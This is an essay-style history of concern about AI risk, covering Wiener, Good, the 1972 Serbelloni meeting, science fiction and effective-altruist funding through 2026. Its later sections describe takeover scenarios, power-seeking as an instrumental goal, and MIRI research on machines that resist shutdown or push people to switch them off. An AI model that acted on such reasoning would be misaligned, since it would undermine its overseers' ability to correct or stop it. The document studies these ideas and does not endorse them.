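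Wiener's 1960 article doesn't discuss labour, but his books do, and people who quote the article have left the books out. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted an abrupt and final end to the demand for purely repetitive factory work. In a passage from *Cybernetics* (1948), reprinted on a website as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he regretted that trade unions were poorly equipped to deal with the new machines. He didn't believe that scientists could suppress the new science. He wrote that he and his colleagues could only hand it over to the existing world, "and this is the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". It is right to call Wiener a founder of concern about AI risk, but equally right to call him a founder of concern about automation and jobs, or about military AI.

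Of the three founders' texts, Wiener's also comes closest to a current policy dispute. He ended by questioning the "naive assumption" that the faster we rush to use new powers, the better. Amodei's September 2026 call to pace AI development is somewhat similar in spirit, but Wiener asked scientists to imagine where their work might lead and didn't propose any limits.

### Good and the intelligence explosion

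Good had been Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. His argument is the shortest of the three, and later writers have built on it most. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

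I think "unquestionably" is too strong, the kind of word a mathematician should have been wary of.

The definition guarantees that the machine can make another improvement, but not that the improvements stay large. If the first redesign makes the machine 10% better and each later one achieves half as much as the one before, the total gain levels off at about 20%. If each redesign achieves at least as much as the last, the total gain has no such limit. Piper thinks useful AI will very likely speed up AI research to some extent, but is much less certain about a sudden leap to superintelligence.

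Good gives little space to danger in the paper, which runs from page 31 to page 88. His section on ultraintelligent machines and their value fills about four of those pages. Most of the rest concerns meaning, memory and a theory of how groups of brain cells work together, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use artificial neural circuits.

The documentary filmmaker Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good almost always leave out two things. One is the condition at the end of Good's famous sentence: a superintelligent machine is the last invention we need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Piper cuts this condition, which is odd in an essay about the danger. But Barrat exaggerates a little, because Burden and colleagues keep it, as did the novelist and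 mathematician Vernor Vinge in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*.

The more important omission is the opening sentence of Good's paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He wanted people to build one soon. An opponent of regulation could quote that sentence as fairly as Piper quotes the one about the last invention.

Good's views also changed. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already described the intelligence explosion and said that it might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiography for an award ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should now read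 "extinction", because international competition would stop us from preventing a machine takeover. Piper's claim that Good agreed with Turing is clearly right for 1998, but Good was far more hopeful in 1965.

By the mid-1960s the general public could read about the fear too. In *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) told Fortune's business readers that the computer was making an ancient fear, that our devices might overwhelm us, more real.

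### Five days at Villa Serbelloni

From 11 to 15 June 1972, some of the field's leading researchers met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss such fears. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in New York and London. Donald Michie, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker and close friend of Good, ran machine intelligence research at Edinburgh. He spent almost two years persuading the Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted the meeting, to support it. His original title was "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but by the time the group met, "implications" had replaced "responsibility" and the title no longer mentioned the worker.

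Ten men took part. Michie, John McCarthy, Cordell Green, Peter Landin and John Alan Robinson came from universities. (Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but he had moved to Stanford a decade earlier.) Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow worked for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. The only outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended, but the villa's director, William Olson, classed her with the other wives as a "non-conferee". Olson thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

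Michie's reading list included Good's 1965 paper and a recent article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT. Michie relied most on a 1971 paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, who argued that technologies do harm in ways nobody expects. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and so to disease. Wiener's 1960 article was not on the list.

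Green's unpublished outline of the discussions lists these risks:

- loss of freedom, as people hand decisions over to machines
- loss of control, because people can't understand complex systems
- automatic networks that run cities without regard for human values
- help for "political megalomaniacs"
- "democratic tyranny", through better ways to detect, persuade and coerce people
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence

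Michie also handed out a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. The questions were when machines would approach the intelligence of adult humans, whether human intellectual and cultural life would then improve, waste away or stay much the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

The group discussed remedies, such as having the state control access to large databases and having researchers write programs that understood other programs. But the statement they all signed at the end committed them to nothing. It acknowledged that computing would have increasingly important social consequences and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

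### Why they put it off

Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous". Her best evidence is that the group had just spent five days speculating in some detail. She also points to research funding. The mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing British AI research for its public funder, and Michie knew before the meeting that the review would threaten his grants. In April 1971 Michie had planned to discuss only threats, including unemployment and military dangers. By June 1972 the agenda also covered benefits, and Green's report gave threats and benefits roughly equal space.

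The timing fits Powell's explanation, but she says only that the review might have influenced Michie, and leaves the balance of motives to future research. Someone could also sincerely think it was time to discuss a danger but too early to act on it, especially when the machines could do very little. McCarthy seems to have had a different reason for waiting, which could also have been sincere. He expected AI itself to help people understand the consequences of their policies.

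Powell also corrects the historian Margaret Boden, who wrote in a 2016 book on AI that McCarthy had refused to go to Lake Como because he thought it too soon to speculate. The foundation's records list him as an expert speaker, and his planned speech survives. The correction matters because Boden's version makes the field's leaders look indifferent to the consequences of their work, when several of them had crossed an ocean to discuss them. But Powell cites the same page of Boden's book for McCarthy's phrase "too early to speculate", so the phrase also needs some caution.

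Weizenbaum usually appears in histories of this period as the lone critic. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he condemned AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for failing to ask what their work would do to people. He had already objected, in the article on Michie's reading list, to the habit of trusting computer scientists to protect the public from computers. He wanted "human answers" to human questions, and worried about how computers would change our image of ourselves. Michie and McCarthy reviewed the book, and Michie accused him of demagogy.

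Powell shows that the two sides had more in common than this quarrel suggests. The Serbelloni group also worried about programs that nobody understands and about human self-image. They differed from Weizenbaum mainly in their faith in the research, though he was also much more willing than others in the field to criticise it in public.

Michie, one of the founders, spent years trying to get his colleagues to take up the subject, but they would not. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little interest. He tried to hold another conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. He then looked elsewhere for help, and invited a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams.

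### What 67 computer scientists thought

Michie gave a version of his questionnaire to a larger group, and *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie 1973), published in *Nature*, reports the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they split roughly evenly between those who expected human-level intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. They also split roughly evenly between rating the risk of takeover "negligible" and "substantial", and far fewer rated it "overwhelming".

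Michie's survey is better evidence than any quotation from Turing that the worry was not fringe in its early days, because a large share of a group of ordinary specialists thought the risk substantial, while one famous person's opinion could have been eccentric. However, about as many of the specialists thought the risk negligible, and nobody now knows how Michie chose the 67 or what they took "take-over" to mean.

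The survey's respondents were not wild optimists about the technology either. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observed that almost three quarters of their predictions had not yet been proved wrong. She also knew of no other survey about human-level AI from the next three decades, which suggests that there was little follow-up to this one.

### The gap between 1973 and 2000

The story of the founders is correct about dates, but its suggestion of an unbroken tradition from Turing to the present is weaker.

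Burden and colleagues' history covers very little of the gap. Its account of early ideas goes from Good's paper to *The Ignorance Explosion*, and then to Vinge's 1993 essay, which quotes Good at length and raises the possibility of human extinction. It then turns to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The account omits Wiener, the Serbelloni meeting and Michie's survey. Piper says that researchers neglected the problem for decades, and that superintelligence was mostly a topic for futurists and transhumanists. As late as 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe", or beyond it. The concern can therefore fairly be called "not fringe" in 1972 and 2023, but not in most of the years between.

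Later readers also did much to turn these texts into a canon. Muehlhauser (2012), then head of Yudkowsky's institute, posted a timeline of early ideas about AI risk on LessWrong. Every field looks for its ancestors, and there is nothing improper in that, but people who search the past for agreement will find it more easily than disagreement and may miss how different the arguments were. Turing expected machines to outthink us and never die. Wiener feared fast machines with the wrong purpose, and Good foresaw machines that improve themselves. The usual modern argument that AI could cause human extinction combines all of these ideas, and Good came closest to it, in 1959.

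The founders' warnings were not independent of each other either. Turing and Good talked about intelligent machines over games of chess at Bletchley Park. Michie, a friend of Good's at Bletchley, put Good's paper on the reading list at Serbelloni. These three shouldn't count as independent sources. Wiener, who worked in America and started from control theory, is a better candidate for a second independent source, although he and Turing had both read Butler.

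### Rival lessons from 1972

The Serbelloni meeting is useful to people who want strict AI rules now. Experts there named loss of control, mass surveillance and an international race as risks, but decided it was too early to act. Their successors face the same risks with much more powerful machines. People often object to proposed AI laws by saying it is too early, and nobody in 1972 set a date or a test for when it would be time to act.

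Powell instead sees a group so absorbed in future machines with human-level intelligence that it neglected the harms that might occur along the way, and she finds the same fault in researchers who now concentrate on artificial general intelligence. Her reading supports the complaint that fears about the distant future displace concern about present harms. The group did prefer forecasting to politics, but its list included surveillance and the abuse of political power as well as loss of control, and it postponed action on all of them. There is also no sign that these men would have worked on present harms if they had worried less about the future; judging by Michie's later failures, most would have gone back to their research.

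In one respect, the record complicates the case for early legislation. As Powell notes, many of the harms the Serbelloni group predicted did occur, but through neural networks, whereas the group had mostly worked on programs that reason with symbols and rules. A law written around that technology might have missed the systems that later caused the harm. Rules about uses, such as the controls Green suggested on access to large databases, would have been more likely to last.

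## Science fiction as a source and as a dismissal

At the end of his 1951 radio talk, Turing compared a takeover by machines to the one in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Anyone who wants to call AI risk concern science fiction can therefore quote a founder of computer science. People who dismiss the concern this way usually combine three claims: that novelists stated the worry before scientists did, that scientists got it from the novelists, and that the danger is therefore imaginary. The first claim is largely true, and the second is true of some scientists. But the danger could be real even if every scientist who feared AI had got the idea from a novel.

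Nuclear weapons show that a danger can appear in fiction first and still be real. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year, and later said he knew what it would mean because he had read Wells. Wells also wrote about an invasion from Mars, which has not happened. Novelists choose dangers that make good plots, so a story is little evidence for or against the danger it describes.

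### Butler's machines

Samuel Butler was a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand when a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" in June 1863. The letter applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. Butler argued that machines were improving much faster than animals ever had, and that people bred them by building, feeding and repairing them. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, probably well treated but no longer in charge, and he proposed "war to the death" against every machine.

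The letter is mock-serious and not really fiction. Butler turned the idea into fiction in *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country that has destroyed all machinery invented in the previous 271 years, because a professor's book persuaded people that machines would replace them. The narrator also reports a reply to the professor, that machines are only extra limbs for the people who use them. Readers still disagree about how seriously Butler meant any of it.

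Turing listed the chapters on machines from Butler's *Erewhon* among the references to his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, and he mentioned the book again on the radio. But nothing suggests that Butler was the reason he expected machines to take control. He gave his own reasons and used *Erewhon* as an example his listeners might know. Wiener used "The Monkey's Paw" in much the same way. His point about badly chosen goals doesn't depend on the story, since his bottle factory example illustrates it just as well.

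### Robots, the Three Laws and HAL

In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, a company makes artificial workers out of something like flesh and sells them cheaply around the world, until they revolt and kill everyone except one man. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. It is at least as much about factories and cheap labour as about intelligence. Its plot resembles later fears of an AI takeover, but there is no record that it led Turing or Wiener to their warnings.

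Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. In "Runaround" (1942) he gave his robots Three Laws. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Much of the fun in his stories comes from how the laws go wrong. In this one, a robot on Mercury receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself, so it circles the pool at the distance where that drive balances its drive to obey.

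Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, credited this Asimov story with starting him thinking about how minds might work. It drew him towards building AI rather than fearing it. Asimov's laws have also reached policymakers. In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that opened with references to Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Čapek. It said the laws should apply to designers and operators because they could not be turned into code.

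With *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the influence ran mostly from science to fiction. Good and Minsky both advised its director, Stanley Kubrick, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel credits them with a 1980s breakthrough in neural networks that made the ship's computer, HAL, possible. In the novel, HAL turns on the crew because it has conflicting orders to give them accurate information and to hide the mission's purpose from them. The claim that AI researchers got their fears from HAL is wrong at least about Good, who had already written about machines exterminating humanity in 1959.

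Good also learned from fiction. In his 1965 paper, he found it curious that people so seldom discussed, outside science fiction, how to keep an ultraintelligent machine under control, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He considered a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and answered that the machine could improve itself instead.

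The best evidence that fiction produced the worry comes from Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computing in San Diego. In his 1993 essay on the singularity, the point at which machines surpass us and the future becomes unpredictable, he said that science fiction writers had felt its effects first. When they tried to extrapolate technology, they ran into "an opaque wall across the future", and Vinge saw this difficulty as one way of discovering the problem with AI. But he also gave reasons that don't depend on fiction. For example, he rejected rules like Asimov's because he thought rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and competition would then favour more dangerous machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky has traced his own interest in the subject to a passage in one of Vinge's story collections, which he read as a teenager.

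### Andreessen's nightmares

The investor Marc Andreessen makes the plainest dismissal in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), where he writes that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares" in updated forms like "Frankenstein, Oppenheimer, and Terminator". The comparison is fair, since Prometheus stole fire from the gods for humanity and suffered for it, and Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus". Hagy (2023) summarised Andreessen's argument as saying that people need to get past this fear.

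Andreessen was opposing a set of ideas rather than a particular bill. According to Fortune (2023), his enemies included social responsibility, trust and safety work, sustainability and tech ethics. He also listed "existential risk", and wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder". The dismissal was therefore aimed at AI ethics critics as much as at people who fear extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev also observe that he linked people who care about equality and safety to the same old dystopian stories.

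J. Robert Oppenheimer is the odd name in the list because he was a real physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Andreessen also draws on fiction and legend himself. He calls AI a "philosopher's stone", the substance that alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold, and the manifesto's list of patron saints includes John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. This doesn't make his optimism wrong, but he can't consistently count literary origins against other people's fears.

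### What Vance meant by "Frankenstein"

In September 2026, Vice President JD Vance also invoked Frankenstein, but to make a different argument. *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (Times of Oman, 2026) quotes his remarks on the All-In podcast at length. Vance asked why people at the frontier of AI were saying they had built Frankenstein and then proposing a "one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told them. If it was too late to stop, he said, they should build defences. He complained that companies couldn't get the tools they wanted to protect themselves from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models.

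Vance opposed regulation and any slowdown that came with it, but he did not call the danger fictional. A person who thinks a monster is imaginary has no reason to demand weapons against it. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reported that Vance called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said that Americans should not be scared. On the podcast, though, he said that Amodei was sincere and that his appeal was "not about regulatory capture". These statements seem to conflict, unless the "Trojan horse" remark was about other companies.

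The press read the remark in opposite ways. CBN News' headline, *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026), presented Vance as warning about AI. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called the remark a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy. The CBN headline is closer to what Vance said and fits his earlier comments. Lotz (2026) had reported his unease two weeks before in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*. Galbraith questions whether Vance meant the remark, which can't be determined from his words alone.

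Vance's argument has two weaknesses. Amodei had asked for agreements between companies and between governments, not for a world government. More importantly, telling each company to stop does nothing about the fear of competitors that Coxon described. In Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein does something close to what Vance advises. He begins making a companion for his creature, then tears it apart because he fears that the pair's children might threaten the human race. But Frankenstein had no competitors, so his decision was enough to end the project.

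### O'Sullivan and the neglected present

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, has different politics from Andreessen and Vance. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, he writes that fears of superintelligence echo "the speculative lineage of science fiction". His examples are Asimov's laws, HAL and the runaway networks of the novelist William Gibson. He says that what used to be a thought experiment in stories now serves as "a quasi-political forecast". He wants attention to return to people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements are directed by an algorithm.

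When O'Sullivan says that a fear "echoes" fiction, he is claiming a resemblance. He doesn't try to show that any scientist got the idea from Asimov or Gibson. Most of his history is about Cold War strategists, Yudkowsky's institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and effective altruist money. He also slightly oversimplifies that history. He writes that the mathematician John von Neumann, as Stanislaw Ulam recalled him in 1958, spoke of machines that improve their own design. But Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology in general, and the idea of self-improving machines came from Good.

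O'Sullivan's conclusions are more moderate than his rhetoric. He accepts that abstract reasoning about superintelligence helped clarify questions of control. He suggests limits on surveillance and protection for content moderators, and also that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction want the last two measures as well. So even O'Sullivan does not treat the roots of their concern in science fiction as a reason to reject the strictest measures they propose. He objects to who is in charge of the subject and what gets left out.

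### Early warning or old story

Critch and Russell (2023) use the same precursors for the opposite purpose in *TASRA*, a paper that classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies. They write that the risk "was first recognized in fiction", and name Butler's letter and *R.U.R.* before Turing, Wiener and Good. They want more regulation, and point out that the United States has no agency for algorithms with reach comparable to the Food and Drug Administration's. In their account, Butler and Čapek noticed a real risk, and the scientists later worked out the details.

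Both versions use the same dates, but people make different assumptions about how the scientists came to share the novelists' concern. If Turing and Wiener had good reasons of their own, Butler looks like the first person to spot the problem, but if they had none, they seem to be retelling a story they had enjoyed. Names and dates can't settle which is true, so most readers will interpret them according to what they already thought of the scientists' reasons. Critch and Russell assume that there was a risk to recognise when they use the word "recognized".

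Samuel Butler looks prescient because later readers picked out the part of his argument that suits computers. He was writing about the machines of 1863, and following his advice would have meant destroying steam engines and pocket watches. Judging how well fiction warns of danger requires counting the predicted disasters that never happened as well as those that did, and people who cite Butler don't do this.

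Fiction has also shaped the hopes of people who build AI. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, note that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all said they like Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superior machines look after people in a society without poverty. The influence on Musk is easy to document, because his rocket company SpaceX named its landing ships after Banks's spaceships. If a literary source made a prediction worthless, the prediction that superintelligence will bring abundance would be as worthless as the prediction that it will cause extinction.

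### What the stories distort

Even if fiction can't settle whether the danger is real, it may affect how people picture it. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who were then studying stories about AI at Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for a 2019 paper, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted what they found into four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear:

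- living much longer, and losing one's identity
- freedom from work, and becoming obsolete
- having one's desires met, and no longer needing other people
- power over others, and an uprising by the machines

Takeover is therefore one fear among four, although many of the films are about it. Cave and Dihal argued that such stories can influence how people develop and regulate AI even when the stories have little to do with the technology. In a British survey they published with Kate Coughlan the same year, a quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

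The most obvious distortion in films about AI is the robot body, which is there because a villain with red eyes is easier to film than a program running in a data centre. Films also tend to make the machine angry. A voter who has learned about AI from them may think the worry is unfounded once someone explains that software has no feelings.

The usual technical arguments don't depend on anger. Wiener's factory ruins its owner simply by making too many bottles. The modern version, which O'Sullivan describes accurately, is that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to seek power and resources, because these help with most goals. This may be wrong, but it doesn't require malice, consciousness or a humanoid body. A system that harms people does have to affect the physical world, through networks, automated factories or people who follow its instructions, so sceptics who ask exactly how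 software would kill everyone are questioning a real part of the argument.

But researchers sometimes do import the human features. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that they often described it in human terms. A considerable share tied loss of control to mental states such as consciousness or sentience, often without showing how a machine would acquire them. The review's abstract describes such concerns as "once confined to science fiction", which can't be right, since Wiener raised them in *Science* in 1960.

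Their finding is a fair criticism of the papers that make this assumption, but not of the others. The review quotes one definition, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, that requires only that a system surpass people in important areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. The review also left out blogs and books, where Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that much of the debate takes place.

The influence of fiction may be harder to spot in the assumption that there will be one machine with a plan. An uprising needs a leader. In 2023 Critch and Russell noted that most research papers on such risks had focused on a single misaligned system. Their own story, "The Production Web", has no leader. Companies automate their management because those that don't fall behind. Automated mining, construction, transport and manufacturing firms come to trade mostly with each other, until they no longer need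 human customers or staff. Nobody intends any harm, but the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down.

This resembles Butler's letter, in which people also lose control by depending on machines they have to look after. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and must spend their lives protecting the trees.

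A story like this can also mislead, because each added detail makes it more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. Critch and Russell partly guard against this by restating the plot as four general steps. A sceptic can then ignore details such as the mining companies and dispute whichever step matters most, such as the claim that people would fail to agree on when to slow down.

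## What effective altruists and rationalists built

Donald Michie spent years in the 1970s looking for money and colleagues to study the dangers of machine intelligence, and found very little of either. Effective altruists and rationalists later found plenty of both, so people often say that AI risk concern is their product. This is largely right in the sense that they paid for and staffed much of the field, but effective altruists did not have the idea first. Even the modern version of the argument is some years older than their movement.

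### An institute meant to build AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The institute, called MIRI since 2013, acknowledges in its own history that they wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral, but he looked into the question and decided he was wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 blog post, he dates the realisation to late 2002, when he looked back at AI plans he had made in 1997. He had already published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, so the change was probably more gradual.

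MIRI still planned to build superintelligence itself. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its tax filings listed its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006. Wei Dai, who argued against the plan, writes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that everyone on LessWrong knew about it twelve years earlier, but evidence of it is now hard to find. An Open Philanthropy grant page said MIRI was founded to "help humanity prepare" for machines that surpass us, which sounds much tamer. MIRI has now given up on building superintelligence and wants governments to stop everyone else from building it.

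Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast and later changed his mind, which counts against the claim that a gloomy philosophy produced the worry. But we have only his own account of his reasons, and they may have been bad. The same history supports critics who say that the people who fear AI and the people who build it come from one small circle. Dai recounts that Shane Legg got the idea of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a machine with human-level ability in all areas), from a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind ten years later, after Yudkowsky had provided an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel.

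### The argument before the movement

The best-known thought experiment about AI risk comes from a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In it, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. A more modest goal doesn't obviously help. Burden and colleagues explain that a machine told to make a million paperclips and then shut down could never be quite certain it had counted correctly, so it might turn the planet into a counting machine instead.

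Two ideas support the story. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that a machine could have almost any goal, however intelligent it is, so we can't rely on an intelligent one to be kind. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to that goal. If both are right, and people can't say precisely what they want, a superintelligence would probably come into conflict with us. Burden and colleagues question the assumption that the machine would single-mindedly maximise some measure of success. Humans are the most generally intelligent species we know of and don't seem to behave that way.

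An off switch is hard to design, at least for a machine of this kind. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI studied what happens when designers reward a machine for letting people shut it down. The machine will resist shutdown if the reward is too low, and will try to get people to press the button if the reward is too high. Burden and colleagues report that a machine made indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run has a reason to take large risks, because it loses nothing by being shut down when they fail.

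Most of this came before effective altruism. The paperclip paper appeared in 2003, and Omohundro's paper and a much-read chapter by Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk both appeared in 2008. Giving What We Can started in 2009, and the movement didn't have a name until December 2011, when seventeen people chose one by vote, as William MacAskill recalls in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. (Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, but Yudkowsky had abandoned the opposite view a decade earlier.)

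Others came to worry about AI by different routes. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned about self-replicating machines in *Wired* in April 2000. The American judge Richard Posner discussed dangerous AI in a 2004 book on catastrophes. A MIRI post quoted on Timelines Wiki says his analysis appears to be independent of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's.

The founders of effective altruism knew about concerns over AI from the start. Their Oxford organisations shared offices with Bostrom's institute. The phrase "effective altruism" had appeared in 2003 on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran, where a contributor argued that working towards the Singularity did more good than giving $1,000 to an AIDS charity. The people who voted on the name in 2011 apparently came up with it independently. In an abstract reposted by the forum user blakestacey, Mollie Gleiberman, who has studied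 the movement, calls it a "common misunderstanding" that effective altruism was about poverty and then suddenly embraced AI.

### Effective altruist money turns to AI

Yudkowsky recruited through his writing. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, and in 2009 these became the core of LessWrong. MIRI now describes the posts as part of his "field-building", which means creating a research field by finding people and giving them training, money and somewhere to publish. MIRI's early money came from technology investors such as Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

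The people who later directed the most money were unconvinced about AI risk at first. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In 2012 he posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) on LessWrong and declined to recommend the institute to donors. GiveWell was then working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and this partnership became Open Philanthropy. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and gave MIRI $500,000, while stating strong reservations about MIRI's research.

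In between, neural networks had improved quickly, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2015 the new Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark event. Later that month Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. It awarded roughly the first $7 million to 37 teams, including those of Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon and Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State, both established computer scientists from outside the movement. Musk wasn't part of the movement either, although he later called MacAskill's 2022 book a close match for his own philosophy.

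| Year | Funder | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute, for the same research programme | about $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | about $5.6 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million |
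| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | The same | $351 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | The same | on track for over $1 billion |

The OpenAI grant was the largest of its time and is still the hardest to judge. It gave Karnofsky a board seat at a company trying to build AGI, and Open Philanthropy saw this as a chance to make the company more careful. Open Philanthropy's page about the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties was better than hiding them, but it did not remove the conflict of interest.

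MIRI, which many people take to be the centre of the movement, received much less. Open Philanthropy had given it a little over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That is about half of what OpenAI received in one grant.

The totals for 2024 to 2026 come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. It still funds other causes, and AI's share of its giving in 2025 was about a third. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving grew by more than half that year, to over $1 billion. In 2026 it also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, mostly in global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) announces further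 funding, including $2 billion for malaria.

Nobody knows what share of all AI safety funding this represents. AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety research, and governments now spend a lot too, beginning in 2023 with an initial £100 million for Britain's AI taskforce. Even Coefficient Giving's share is hard to count. In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* put its spending on AI since January 2024 at more than $205 million. Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, presumably because they cover more kinds of work and include grants not yet published at the time. It is safe to say that Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder, and that many non-profits in the field would shrink or close without it.

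The next large donors may be people who got rich from AI. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, written before the company listed its shares, Stan (2026) tied $40 billion a year in future funding to two stock-market listings. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that older donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would hurt both the companies and their critics.

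### From student to safety researcher

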